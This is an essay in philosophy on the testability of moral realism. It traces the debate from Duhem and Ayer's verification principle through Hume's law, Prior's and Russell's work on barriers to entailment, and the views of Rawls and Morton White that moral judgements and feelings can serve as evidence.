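# Do Moral Claims Predict Observations? The Testability of Moral Realism

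## What it means for a claim to predict an observation

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true, and true independently of what anyone believes or feels about them. A moral realist who calls slavery wrong thinks it would still have been wrong if everyone alive had approved of it. One of the oldest objections to this view is about evidence. Physicists, doctors and detectives check their beliefs against what they see, hear and measure, and drop the beliefs that fail. It is not obvious that anyone can do the same with the belief that slavery is wrong. If nobody can, it is fair to ask what reason there is to think that such beliefs describe anything.

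The dispute goes back at least to the 1930s, when the British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued that moral sentences express feelings and state no facts. It took its present shape in 1977, when J. L. Mackie and Gilbert Harman each published a book arguing that nothing in human experience requires moral facts to explain it. Some realists answer that moral claims can be tested against experience about as well as scientific claims can. Others answer that mathematicians do not check their theorems against experience either, and nobody thinks less of mathematics for it. Judging these answers requires knowing what a test is and what people propose to test.

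### Moral realism and its rivals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), which Geoffrey Sayre-McCord revised in July 2026, is a good current statement of the positions. Sayre-McCord sorts them by whether people who make moral claims purport to report facts and whether any of those claims are true.

Realists answer yes to both. They hold that "Nigel has an obligation to keep his promise" works like "Nyx is a black cat", in that each sentence is true if things are as the speaker describes them.

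Error theorists agree that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts, but hold that there are no such facts. The usual comparison is with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. The chemists meant to describe something real, but phlogiston doesn't exist.

Non-cognitivists deny that moral claims are attempts at description. On their view, a person who calls cruelty wrong is mainly expressing disapproval or telling others not to be cruel. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* illustrates this by translating "Setting a kitten on fire is wrong" as "Boo to setting a kitten on fire!" A boo is neither true nor false, so evidence cannot confirm it.

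Sayre-McCord treats independence from human attitudes as an extra commitment that only some accounts of realism include. Realism with that commitment is the interesting kind for questions about testing, because if wrongness consisted in most people's disapproval, a reliable opinion poll would be enough to confirm a moral claim.

Realists also disagree about what kind of fact a moral fact is. Naturalists hold that moral facts are natural facts, open to empirical study like any others. A naturalist might propose that goodness is whatever satisfies the desires people want to have, and defend this as a discovery, like the discovery that water is H2O. Nobody could have learned the chemistry of water by reflecting on the word "water", so it is no objection to the proposal that reflecting on the word "good" doesn't reveal the nature of goodness. Non-naturalists hold that moral facts are not natural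 facts. Many draw on G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that for any natural property, a competent speaker can sensibly ask whether the things that have it are good.

If wrongness is a natural property, as naturalists hold, it presumably has effects that people can look for. Non-naturalists cannot appeal to such effects as easily, and several of them prefer to model moral knowledge on mathematics and logic.

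### From hypothesis to prediction

Yasenchuk's doctoral thesis, *A Critique of Assimilative Moral Realism* (1995), argues against realists who liken moral inquiry to science. Yasenchuk illustrates scientific testing with four-part reasoning about Newton's theory of gravitation and the planet Venus.

1. Hypothesis: every body attracts every other body with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them, and Newton's three laws of motion hold.
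2. Auxiliary assumption: Venus and the sun undergo no forces except their gravitational pull on each other.
3. Auxiliary assumption: both bodies move through a hard vacuum.
4. Prediction: Venus moves as Kepler's three laws describe, on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, sweeping out equal areas in equal times, and with a period fixed by its average distance from the sun.

An auxiliary assumption is a further premise needed to derive a prediction from a hypothesis. Newton's theory alone is compatible with almost any observable motion, including bouncing balls and climbing rockets, because forces other than gravity may be at work. Astronomers can predict where Venus will be only after they add assumptions about what else, if anything, is acting on it. An observational consequence is a statement, like this prediction, that perception can check and that follows from the hypothesis together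 with the stated assumptions.

Suppose the astronomers look and Venus is not where the hypothesis and both assumptions together predict. Then at least one of the three is false, but we can't determine which by logic alone. Venus does depart very slightly from a perfect Keplerian ellipse, but nobody counts this as evidence against Newton's theory. The other planets also pull on Venus, so the assumption that only the sun does is strictly false.

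The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment can never condemn a single hypothesis in isolation, only a whole group of them. One of his examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Newton's followers combined this theory with assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, and derived that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. Many people thought this refuted the projectile theory, but Duhem thought it showed only that at least one of the combined hypotheses was wrong, and that physicists who tried could probably have built a projectile optics that fit the measurement. He compared a physicist with a failing theory to a doctor, who has to infer the source of an illness from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can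 take the watch apart and inspect each wheel.

Scientists still assign blame when a prediction fails, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two cases in which they tried the same remedy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that astronomers had calculated with Newton's theory, they kept the theory and dropped the assumption that the solar system had only seven planets. Adams and Leverrier calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also failed to fit, astronomers proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and the anomaly lasted until Einstein's general theory of relativity. Logic alone could not show that an assumption was at fault in the first case and the theory in the second. Both proposals were respectable because astronomers could look for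 the planet with telescopes. This is why philosophers of science ask for auxiliary assumptions that can be supported without presupposing that the hypothesis under test is true or false.

Duhem made these claims about physics. In the mid-twentieth century, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended them to everything people claim to know, including mathematics and logic. In Quine's view, someone who expects to see brick houses on Elm Street and sees none can revise their belief about the houses, about what brick looks like, or about which street they are on.

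If no hypothesis yields predictions by itself, critics cannot fault moral claims for failing to do so. Yasenchuk reports that the realists Nicholas Sturgeon and David Brink concede that nobody can test a moral theory in isolation, and then point out that the same is true in physics. The concession does little to weaken their position, but they still need to explain which auxiliary assumptions a moral claim can legitimately use.

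### How strongly an observation counts

In practice, most hypotheses make an observation likely or unlikely rather than certain. The usual measure of how strongly the observation counts for or against a hypothesis is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Take a strip of litmus paper, which chemists use to detect acids. Suppose that the strip turns red with probability 0.95 if a liquid is acid, and with probability 0.05 if it is not. (The 0.05 covers stale paper, contaminated beakers and so on.) Someone dips the strip and it turns red. The likelihood ratio is

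0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

The odds after the observation equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This rule is a form of Bayes' theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* derives from the axioms of probability. If acid and not-acid were equally likely at the start, the odds were 1 to 1 and are now 19 to 1, which is 19 chances in 20, or 95%.

How strongly to believe a claim after an observation depends heavily on the claim's starting odds, as well as on the strength of the evidence. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* gives the example of a medical test that comes out positive for 95% of infected people and 2% of uninfected people. The likelihood ratio is 47.5, so a positive result is strong evidence of infection. But if only one person in a thousand is infected, someone who tests positive still has less than a 5% chance of being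 infected. Similarly, a philosopher who finds the idea of moral facts bizarre may reasonably remain unconvinced by an observation that would persuade someone else, even if they agree on its likelihood ratio.

Now suppose the factory dyed the whole batch of paper red by mistake. The strip will be red whether the liquid is acid or water, so the likelihood ratio is 1, the odds don't change, and the red strip is not evidence for either hypothesis. Given the dye, the acid hypothesis predicts a red strip perfectly, but a successful prediction supports a hypothesis only if the observation was less likely on some alternative.

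Repeating observations with a likelihood ratio of 1 provides no evidence, because the ratios of independent observations multiply and the product remains 1. By contrast, fifty independent observations with a ratio of only 1.1 each have a combined ratio of about 117, which is a great deal of evidence. If two hypotheses assign the same probability to every possible observation under the same background assumptions, they do not differ in empirical content, and no experiment could tell them apart.

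The probability of an observation if the hypothesis is false is easy to judge for the litmus paper, because liquids that are not acid are familiar. But moral realism can be false in several quite different ways, and nobody can work out the probability of an observation given only that it is false. For such cases, *Inductive Logic* recommends comparing a hypothesis with its named rivals one at a time. The useful comparisons are therefore realism against error theory and realism against non-cognitivism. Nobody has actual figures even for these. In this debate, the likelihood ratio is mostly useful for making each side say what it would expect to observe if the other side were right.

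Defining prediction in terms of likelihood also connects it with explanation, the word most philosophers in this debate prefer. Lopez notes in *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, a chapter of an open textbook, that people sometimes call the likelihood the "explanatory power" of a hypothesis. When two hypotheses start out equally plausible, preferring the one that makes the evidence more probable is a form of inference to the best explanation. An argument over whether moral facts explain anything is therefore close to an argument over whether any likelihood ratio in their favour exceeds 1.

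### Observation that depends on theory

Testing a theory this way requires observations to compare it with, and people rarely make an observation without relying on some theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009, revised January 2026) uses the example of a thermometer. A nurse who records a patient's temperature as 39 degrees relies on claims about how thermometers behave. If those claims were false, the reading would be worthless, whether or not the nurse had ever thought about them. Philosophers call this kind of observation theory-laden, meaning that its content depends on concepts and beliefs the observer already has. The idea owes much to Norwood Hanson, who argued in 1958 that seeing itself depends on theory in this way.

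Kosso (1998) points out in *Observation* that an observation may depend on some theories without depending on the one it tests. The nurse relies on the physics of thermometers but does not have to assume that the patient has malaria. Without this independence, the test could be circular, since a scientist who sees the world through a theory might see only what suits it.

Moral realists have used theory-ladenness to defend moral judgements. A commuter who sees a man shove an old woman aside to get to a seat may think at once, without any reasoning, that this is wrong. Philosophers call such a judgement a moral observation. A critic will object that the commuter saw only a shove and that the commuter's upbringing supplied the wrongness. The realist can reply that a radiologist who sees a tumour in a grey smudge depends on professional training in the same way. As Sayre-McCord describes this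 reply, people in both science and ethics provisionally accept particular judgements, look for general principles that make sense of them, and then use the principles to correct the judgements that fit badly. Sayre-McCord adds that the process can fail, as it did for the alchemists.

The reply succeeds against anyone who demands observations untouched by prior belief, because scientific observations also depend on prior belief. It does not show that moral observations have a likelihood ratio other than 1. The radiologist's training is valuable because it makes their judgements vary with the presence of tumours. For the commuter's case to be parallel, the commuter's judgements would have to vary with what is actually wrong, and not merely with what their parents disapproved of.

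Chemical and moral disputes also differ in how much shared observations help to resolve them. The philosopher Carl Hempel wanted observation reports to state facts that different observers can all ascertain, such as the position of a pointer on a dial or a change of colour in a test substance. Two chemists who disagree about whether a liquid is acid can fall back on the report that the strip turned red, which still bears on their disagreement. Two commuters who disagree about whether the shove was wrong probably already agree that he pushed her, and that report doesn't help resolve their disagreement unless they share some principle about pushing people.

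### Three questions about moral claims

People who ask whether morality is testable may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can differ.

The claim "cruelty is wrong" predicts nothing by itself. It is a first-order moral claim, a claim about what is right, wrong, good or bad rather than about the status of morality. Someone who accepts it and then visits a school playground has no more idea than before whether the children will be cruel or kind, or whether the teachers will step in. Cruelty could be wrong and still be common, or even universally admired. By Duhem's argument, the failure to predict anything alone is not a defect in the claim.

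Together with other claims, "cruelty is wrong" does seem to predict observations, at least as far as logic is concerned. One such claim is that pupils whom a school treats wrongly leave it sooner than other pupils, whenever they have the choice. The two claims imply that pupils who suffer cruelty at school leave sooner when they have the choice, which can be checked against enrolment records. If the records show no difference, at least one of the two claims is false, as in the Venus example.

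Two doubts remain. First, the added premise is itself moral, in that nobody could gather evidence for it without first having a view about which treatment is wrong. Second, a psychologist who never uses moral words could predict the same records from the premises that cruelty makes pupils miserable and that miserable pupils leave. If that explanation is complete, the records are just as probable whether or not cruelty is wrong, so no number of them would support the moral claim.

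Moral realism and its rivals can predict the same observation. Suppose anthropologists find that people in every society they study condemn unprovoked cruelty to members of their own group. A realist who thinks that humans can detect moral facts would expect this. So would an error theorist who thinks that evolution favoured creatures disposed to cooperate, and that moral condemnation helps to sustain cooperation. On those assumptions, the finding does little to separate the two views. Critics of realism generalize the point. In Sayre-McCord's summary of their charge, people with our experiences, upbringing and culture would believe what we believe whether or not there were any moral facts. If so, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every moral belief that anyone has ever held. The best-known source of this charge is Harman's 1977 challenge. Realists who accept the challenge have to find an observation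 for which the ratio is not 1, while those who take mathematics as their model deny that they need to.

Whether a particular moral claim is true and whether moral realism is true are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the other. Suppose two politicians agree that a state may punish people only if doing so reduces crime. Crime statistics then bear directly on whether the state may keep a particular punishment, and the politicians can have a sensible empirical argument about it. An error theorist can follow every step of that argument and still think that the principle the politicians share is false, along with every other moral principle. A non-cognitivist can regard the principle as a policy that both politicians endorse. The politicians have used one moral claim to test another, but they have not tested moral realism.

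A moral principle can fail a test without undermining realism, because realism requires only that some moral claims be true. Similarly, physicists gave up Newton's theory as the full account of Mercury's orbit without concluding that there are no facts about how planets move.

Non-cognitivism gives us an extra reason to keep the questions apart. Yasenchuk observes that a person can find out by looking whether there is an apple on a table, but not whether the sentence "there is an apple on the table" is the sort that can be true or false. That depends on what the sentence means. Yasenchuk infers that no result from testing moral claims can refute non-cognitivism, since it is a theory about the meaning of moral sentences. This inference seems right. Yasenchuk's further claim, that questions of meaning belong to conceptual analysis and not to empirical testing, is more doubtful, because researchers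 can study how people use moral words and what they take themselves to be doing when they argue about right and wrong.

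## Ayer's demand for verification, 1936–1960

Non-cognitivism is a theory about what moral sentences mean, but A. J. Ayer, its best-known early defender, reached it through a demand for evidence. Ayer had studied briefly at the University of Vienna, and he felt closest to the logical positivists there, who took science as their model of knowledge. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), he argued that much of traditional philosophy is literally nonsense because no experience could count for or against it. He then applied the same standard to moral judgements.

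### The verification principle

Ayer's principle is that a sentence states something true or false only if it is analytic or empirically verifiable. An analytic sentence is true purely because of what its words mean, like "all bachelors are unmarried", and Ayer counted all of logic and mathematics as analytic. A sentence is verifiable if someone who understands it knows which observations would lead them to accept or reject it. His example of a sentence that fails was a remark he said he had picked at random from the idealist philosopher F. H. Bradley, that the Absolute "enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress". Ayer could not think of any observation that would settle whether this was true.

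Ayer required a claim to be verifiable in principle, even if nobody had yet made the observations. In 1936 nobody could look at the far side of the moon, but people knew what it would be like to see mountains there, so the claim that there are some met his requirement.

Ayer did not require that a factual statement be provable. No finite number of poisonings proves that arsenic is always poisonous, and no document proves conclusively what happened in the remote past. If only provable sentences had meaning, the laws of science and most of history would be nonsense. Karl Popper had proposed refutability as the test instead, but Ayer rejected it because, as Duhem had argued, an observation refutes a hypothesis only if we hold other assumptions fixed. Ayer settled on a weaker condition, that a statement is factual if, together with some other premises, it entails an observation statement that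 those premises do not entail by themselves. Newton's theory meets this condition because astronomers can deduce where Venus will be from the theory and assumptions about Venus, but not from the assumptions alone.

### From the principle to emotivism

Ayer's chapter on ethics considers two ways in which moral sentences might state facts. The first is that moral words can be defined in empirical terms. "Right" might mean "generally approved of", "approved of by me", or "productive of the greatest happiness". Any of these definitions would make moral claims testable. Ayer rejected them all because, he argued, a person can say without self-contradiction that some generally approved actions are not right, or that it is sometimes wrong to do what would cause the most happiness.

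The second is that people perceive moral truths by a special intellectual intuition. Ayer answered that what seems certain to one person seems doubtful or false to another, and that intuitionists offer no way to decide between them. A person who claims to "know" that their moral judgement is correct tells us about their psychology, and an opponent can claim to know the opposite just as confidently.

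His argument can be set out like this:

1. A sentence that is not analytic states something true or false only if it is empirically verifiable.
2. "Stealing is wrong" is not analytic.
3. "Stealing is wrong" is verifiable only if "wrong" means the same as some empirical expression.
4. "Wrong", as people use it in moral judgements, does not mean the same as any empirical expression.
5. So "stealing is wrong" is not verifiable.
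6. So "stealing is wrong" states nothing true or false.

Premise 1 is the verification principle, and premise 4 comes from G. E. Moore. Charles Pigden, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two Arguments for Emotivism* (2007), shows how much of Moore's reasoning Ayer kept. Moore thought that if two expressions mean the same, competent speakers can tell by reflecting. He argued that it is always sensible to ask whether things with a given natural property are good, so "good" cannot mean the same as any natural expression. Ayer accepted this. Moore also held that a predicate gets its meaning by standing for a property, and concluded that "good" must stand for a non-natural one. Ayer replied that "good" does not stand for a property at all.

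Moral sentences are obviously not gibberish, so Ayer had to explain what they do. According to his theory, emotivism, they express feelings and arouse them in others. Someone who says "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that you stole the money, and conveys disapproval much as a tone of horror would. "Stealing money is wrong" refers to no particular theft, and amounts to writing "Stealing money!!" with exclamation marks that by convention signal disapproval. Ayer distinguished expressing disapproval from saying that one disapproves. A person can express boredom by yawning without asserting that they are bored, and only the assertion could be false.

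Moore had objected that on any theory like Ayer's, people could never disagree about values. If one person calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, each has only expressed a feeling. Ayer accepted this consequence. He said that when people argue about the morality of an action, they are arguing about its motives, effects and circumstances, hoping that an opponent who gets the facts right will come to feel as they do. If the opponent accepts every fact and still disagrees, people can only resort to abuse. He challenged readers to construct a single argument about value that did not reduce to one about logic or fact.

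Premise 3 is the weakest step, even for someone who accepts the verification principle. Ayer had just argued that a factual statement need not be equivalent to any set of observation statements, so it is odd for him to demand that a moral word be equivalent to an empirical one. Naturalists in particular will reject this demand, since they think goodness may have observable effects even though the definition of "good" doesn't mention them.

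### How the principle failed

Philosophers soon asked whether the principle was itself analytic or verifiable. It does not look analytic, since people who deny it do not seem to contradict themselves, and no obvious observation would verify it. Sir David Ross concluded in 1939 that the principle is meaningless by its own standard. In the introduction to the second edition, in 1946, Ayer replied that he meant it as a definition, though not an arbitrary one, because it picks out the sense of "meaning" in which people understand scientific hypotheses and common-sense statements. He admitted that this was unlikely to impress a metaphysician. It is also unlikely to impress a moral realist, who can reject the definition and so need not accept anything Ayer derived from it.

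Pigden thinks the verification principle is meaningful by its own standard but false, and that Ross was wrong to call it meaningless. Read as a general theory of how language works, it can be tested against what competent speakers take sentences to mean, and that evidence goes against it. Bertrand Russell gave the example that snow fell on Manhattan Island on New Year's Day in the year 1 A.D. Nobody is likely ever to verify this, yet it plainly says something, and either it snowed that day or it didn't. Pigden also argues that emotivism counts against the principle, since a theory of meaning should not imply that almost everyone has misunderstood the word "good". This seems a fair reply to Ayer, who trusted speakers' sense that moral sentences mean something and that "right" does not mean "generally approved of", but not their equally strong sense that moral sentences can be true.

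The weak criterion also had a purely logical flaw, which Isaiah Berlin pointed out. Take any sentence S and any observation statement O. From S together with "if S then O", we can deduce O. We cannot deduce O from "if S then O" alone. So S, whatever it is, satisfies the criterion. Ayer's own illustration, when he conceded the point in 1946, was

- The Absolute is lazy.
- If the Absolute is lazy, this is white.
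- So this is white.

"Stealing is wrong" passes in the same way, because together with "if stealing is wrong, this is white" it entails "this is white". The criterion was supposed to exclude moral sentences from the statements of fact, but it excludes nothing.

Ayer's mistake was to put no limit on the other premises. Someone could have reason to believe "if the Absolute is lazy, this is white" only by already knowing that this is white or that the Absolute is not lazy. An astronomer, by contrast, can support the assumption that Venus moves through a vacuum without first deciding whether Newton was right. Ayer left out the independence requirement that philosophers of science place on auxiliary assumptions.

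Ayer's repair partly achieved this. He called a statement directly verifiable if it is an observation statement, or if together with observation statements it entails a further observation statement that they do not entail alone. He called a statement indirectly verifiable if together with other premises it entails a directly verifiable statement that those premises do not entail alone, and if each of those premises is analytic, directly verifiable, or independently shown to be indirectly verifiable. A non-analytic statement then has literal meaning only if it is directly or indirectly verifiable. The premise about the Absolute and the white thing no longer qualifies.

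Church (1949), in *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, a two-page review of the new edition, showed that the repair does not work. The lecture notes in the University of Notre Dame's *Verificationism* (2011) go through the proof. It needs three observation statements, none of which entails another. Let them be "the kettle is hot", "the cat is asleep" and "it is raining". Let S be any sentence at all, and consider this compound:

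Either the kettle is not hot and the cat is asleep, or it is raining and S is false.

Call the compound C. If we add that the kettle is hot, the first half of C is ruled out, so it is raining. "The kettle is hot" does not entail rain by itself, so C is directly verifiable, and Ayer's rules allow it as a premise. If we add S to C instead, the second half is ruled out, so the cat is asleep. As long as C does not entail by itself that the cat is asleep, S is indirectly verifiable.

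Suppose that C does entail, by itself, that the cat is asleep. Then "it is raining and S is false" must entail it too, since that is one of the two ways for C to be true. Rain alone entails nothing about the cat, so the entailment depends on the denial of S, which makes that denial directly verifiable and so meaningful. Ayer had said, about the existence of God, that the denial of a meaningless sentence is also meaningless. So S has meaning in this case as well.

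Hempel's objection is simpler. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" entails "this is red", so it is verifiable and must be true or false. If it is true, the Absolute is lazy. If it is false although the thing is red, the Absolute is not lazy. Either way, the claim about the Absolute has a truth value. A verifiable sentence can therefore contain a part that contributes nothing to its verification, as moral judgements often do.

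Ayer maintained in 1946 that emotivism was valid on its own account and did not depend on the rest of his philosophy. He was right that a bad argument for a theory does not refute it, but the failure of the verification principle removed the main reason he had given for thinking that moral sentences cannot be true or false. A narrower worry survives, which is that a meaningful sentence can still give us no reason to expect one observation rather than another. A historian who becomes convinced that it snowed on Manhattan that day will not expect to see anything different tomorrow. If moral claims are like this, they may be true or false, but looking at the world will not help us find out which.

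### Can an "ought" entail an "is"?

Any sentence yields predictions if we can combine it with whatever other premises we like. A stricter question is what a moral claim entails given only logic and the meanings of its words.

Philosophers have spent more time on the converse question, whether facts can entail a moral claim. David Hume complained in 1739 that writers on morality move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be, without explaining how the second could follow from the first. "Hume's law" is the thesis that the second never follows from the first. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell compares it with similar barriers to deduction that hardly anyone disputes. For example, we cannot deduce a universal claim from particular ones, or a claim about the future from claims about the past.

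The comparison helps realists. Observations do not entail that stealing is wrong or that arsenic is poisonous. Toxicologists can still test the claim about arsenic because it entails something we can observe, namely that anyone who swallows enough of it falls ill unless something intervenes. So the important question about moral claims is whether they entail anything factual.

The most famous candidate is the principle that "ought" implies "can". Vranas (2007) defends a precise version in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*. He holds that, as a matter of conceptual necessity, anyone who has an obligation at a given time to do something has both the ability and the opportunity at that time to do it. To adapt one of his examples, suppose a woman owes a bank money due at 9 a.m., and at 8:50 a thief takes all she has.

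1. If she ought to repay the loan by nine, then she is able to repay it by nine.
2. She is not able to repay it by nine.
3. So it is not the case that she ought to repay it by nine.

The second premise is an empirical claim that her bank account and empty purse can support. So if the principle is a conceptual truth, observation can refute a moral claim. Vranas says that her original obligation expires, but that new ones typically replace it, such as an obligation to repay as soon as she can.

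His argument for the principle has three steps. If you have an obligation to do something, you have a reason to do it. If you have a reason to do something, it is one of your potential actions. Your potential actions are the ones you have the ability and opportunity to perform. The second step is the contentious one, and he expects some readers to find it more doubtful than the principle itself. Bradley (2024) observes that surprisingly few direct arguments for the principle exist.

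The standard counterexamples involve people who are to blame for their own inability. A student goes to the cinema instead of writing a paper, and three minutes before the deadline has nothing to hand in. Vranas argues that the student's obligation to hand one in has already lapsed, though it may seem to remain. He adds that everyone must agree that it lapses at some point, since nobody is still obliged to meet a deadline a minute after it has passed.

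Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Refutation of 'Ought' Implies 'Can'*, appeal to what ordinary speakers say. In one experiment they describe, participants read about Adams, who has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon, half an hour's drive away. In one version his car breaks down on the way. In the other he decides not to go and stays at home until 11:45. Participants then said whether at 11:45 he still ought to meet his friend at noon. When the car had broken down, 68% denied it. When Adams had chosen to stay at home, 60% agreed that he still ought to meet his friend, although they knew he couldn't. In a separate study by Buckwalter and Turri, 80% chose the statement that a man was obligated to collect a friend from the airport but physically unable to.

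If "ought" entailed "can" the way "bachelor" entails "male", these answers would be surprising, because competent speakers do not call a woman a bachelor. The answers are not conclusive, since people may use "he ought to" loosely to mean "it's his own fault", and other experimenters have concluded that ordinary people do accept the principle. But the answers make it risky to rely heavily on the claim that the principle is true by definition. It could instead be a substantive moral principle, perhaps about fairness. In that case the bank account refutes the claim that the debtor ought to repay only if we also assume this second moral claim, and someone who rejects the principle can still hold that the debtor ought to repay.

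Particular moral judgements carry less controversial factual commitments. "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" cannot be true unless you stole the money. If security footage shows that somebody else took it, the judgement is false, whatever "ought" means. Ayer would have agreed, since he thought the judgement's only factual content was that you stole the money. The general claim that stealing is wrong has no such commitment, since it could be true even if nobody had ever stolen anything.

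### Refutation without confirmation

In science, a hypothesis that survives a test it could have failed usually gains support. Moral claims can gain support in the same way, but only in a thin sense. Suppose you are 80% sure that a borrower still has the money she borrowed. You are 50% sure that she would be obliged to repay if she had it, since the terms of the loan may have been extortionate. If she can't be obliged to do what she is unable to do, your confidence that she ought to repay should be 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Then a bank statement shows that she has the money, and your confidence rises to 50%.

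All of the gain in your confidence comes from the factual question of whether the borrower has the money. You were 50% sure before that a borrower with the money would be obliged to repay, and you still are. One view might hold that she has the money and owes it to the bank, and another that she has the money but owes nothing because the loan was extortionate. Both make the bank statement equally probable, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. Similarly, the footage can establish that you took the money, but your accuser and someone who sees nothing wrong with theft already agree on that. As with Hempel's conjunction about the red thing and the lazy Absolute, the observation supports only one part of the claim.

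### Prior's tea-drinkers

In 1960 the New Zealand logician A. N. Prior produced arguments that seem to show that observation can prove a moral claim outright. Pigden (2025) sets out the best known of them as a dilemma in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*.

The first argument starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either tea-drinking is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because a true statement remains true when we add "or" and anything else. The second argument starts from that "either–or" sentence and the premise that tea-drinking is not common in England. It follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. Both arguments are valid, and one of them must derive a moral conclusion from non-moral premises. It is the first if the "either–or" sentence is moral, and the second if it is not.

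So Hume's law is false if we take it to divide all sentences into two kinds and forbid every inference from one to the other. But the first argument is little help in testing moral claims. Pigden argued in 1989 that it would be just as valid if we replaced "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs". A survey of English tea-drinkers would establish the conclusion whatever came after the "or".

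Gillian Russell has since proved a version of the law that Prior's examples do not refute, and she develops the idea at length in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023). The proof in her paper represents the ways things could go as possible worlds and marks at least one of them as ideal. "She ought to repay" is true if she repays in every ideal world. People with different moral standards mark different worlds as ideal. Russell calls a sentence normative if changing only which worlds are marked can turn it from true to false.

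Changing which worlds are marked as ideal cannot make a true non-normative premise false. So if some non-normative premises are true and a change of marking would make a conclusion false, the premises do not entail that conclusion, because after the change they are true and it is false. Non-normative premises therefore entail a normative conclusion only if, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion is true however we mark the ideal worlds.

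Prior's first argument falls under this exception, because if tea-drinking is common in England, the "either–or" sentence is true on any marking. Inferences from "cannot" to "it is not the case that she ought to", which George Mavrodes used against Hume's law in 1964, also fall under it. If the debtor repays in no possible world, she repays in no ideal world, and "she ought to repay" is false whatever our ideals. The theorem does not apply to Prior's second argument, because that argument has a normative premise.

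Russell's theorem explains in general terms why the refutations are possible and why they have no further consequences. Facts alone can entail a conclusion about what someone ought to do only when that conclusion holds on every moral standard that the model allows, so they never favour one standard over another. This does not vindicate Ayer. Pigden points out that Russell proves the barrier between past and future in the same way, and nobody concludes from that proof that statements about the future are neither true nor false. The theorem also doesn't cover evidence that falls short of entailment, such as the excellent evidence past sunrises give us that the sun will rise tomorrow.

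## White and Quine on moral feelings as evidence, 1951–2005

Gillian Russell's theorem allows for evidence that supports a moral claim without entailing it. The obvious candidates are people's moral judgements and feelings. Most people have given up a principle because it required something that seemed plainly wrong to them, and it is natural to say that they tested the principle and it failed. In the second half of the twentieth century, several American philosophers tried to work out whether this is a test in the scientific sense.

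### Considered judgements as data

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls compared ethics with inductive logic, the study of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Logicians collect particular judgements about how believable a claim is given the evidence, look for general rules that yield those judgements, and check whether the rules help when people are unsure. Rawls proposed doing the same with judgements about whose interests should come first when they conflict.

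Rawls thought some moral judgements were much better data than others. His competent judges are reasonably intelligent and well informed, willing to change their minds, and able to imagine other people's interests as though they were their own. He did not define them by the principles they accept, because he wanted to treat their agreement with a principle as a reason to accept it. Their judgements count as considered moral judgements only if the judge has nothing to gain or fear from the verdict, has looked into the facts of a real dispute, and feels certain, and if other competent judges agree about similar cases.

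Principles pass Rawls's basic test if a person who applied them deliberately would reach the same verdicts as competent people, case by case. Rawls also wanted principles to settle open disputes, much as a scientific theory predicts new facts. And a good principle should sometimes override the judgments used to test it. For example, competent people often blame others for traits those people could not have changed by choice. When someone points out the rule against condemning people for such traits, many of them keep the rule and withdraw the blame.

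A judgement also cannot help to test a principle if the judge reached it by consciously and systematically applying that principle. This independence requirement is carried over from physics.

Rawls's procedure tests first-order moral claims but not moral realism. He said it was irrelevant whether considered judgements come from an intuition of non-natural qualities or from emotions with ordinary psychological and social causes. A non-cognitivist could therefore follow every step and describe the result as a summary of what competent judges approve of. Rawls did think that finding the principles behind these judgements would show that people have a capacity to know right from wrong. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow. Someone could probably find the principles behind well-mannered people's judgements about table manners, but we wouldn't infer from this that etiquette is independent of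 human attitudes.

### White's mother and the litmus paper

Morton White, for a time Quine's colleague at Harvard, gave feelings a larger role. From 1956 onwards he argued that moral beliefs belong in the body of beliefs that, according to Quine, is tested against experience as a whole. The whole body must then fit feelings of moral obligation as well as sensations. According to Pihlström's *Morton White's Philosophy of Culture* (2011), White concluded that ethics is "anchored in experience" and is a science, though a soft one.

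Sinclair (2011), in *Morton White's Moral Pragmatism*, sets out White's main example:

1. Killing a human being is always wrong.
2. The mother ended the life of the fetus she was carrying.
3. Any living fetus that a woman carries is itself a human being.
4. So the mother killed a human being.
5. So what she did was wrong.

Suppose the mother accepts the premises but does not feel that she has done anything wrong. White compares her to a scientist whose observation contradicts a prediction. For illustration, a chemist might deduce that a strip of litmus paper will look red and then see green. The mother and the scientist have each had an experience that does not fit their beliefs, and each can restore the fit in several ways.

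| What to give up | What the mother concludes | What the chemist concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The general principle | Taking a human life is not always wrong. | Litmus paper does not always turn red in acid. |
| The report of what happened | She did not take the fetus's life, because it had already died. | The strip was not litmus paper. |
| The classification | A fetus is not a human being. | The liquid is not an acid. |
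| The rule of logic | The conclusion does not follow from the premises. | The prediction does not follow from the premises. |
| The experience | She did wrong but is too numb to feel it. | The strip is red but looks green in this light. |

White meant the last row seriously. He thought people can be wrong when they report their feelings about an act, just as they can be wrong when they say something looks red. In his view, they may reject a report of their feelings if they have stronger reasons for the conclusion it conflicts with.

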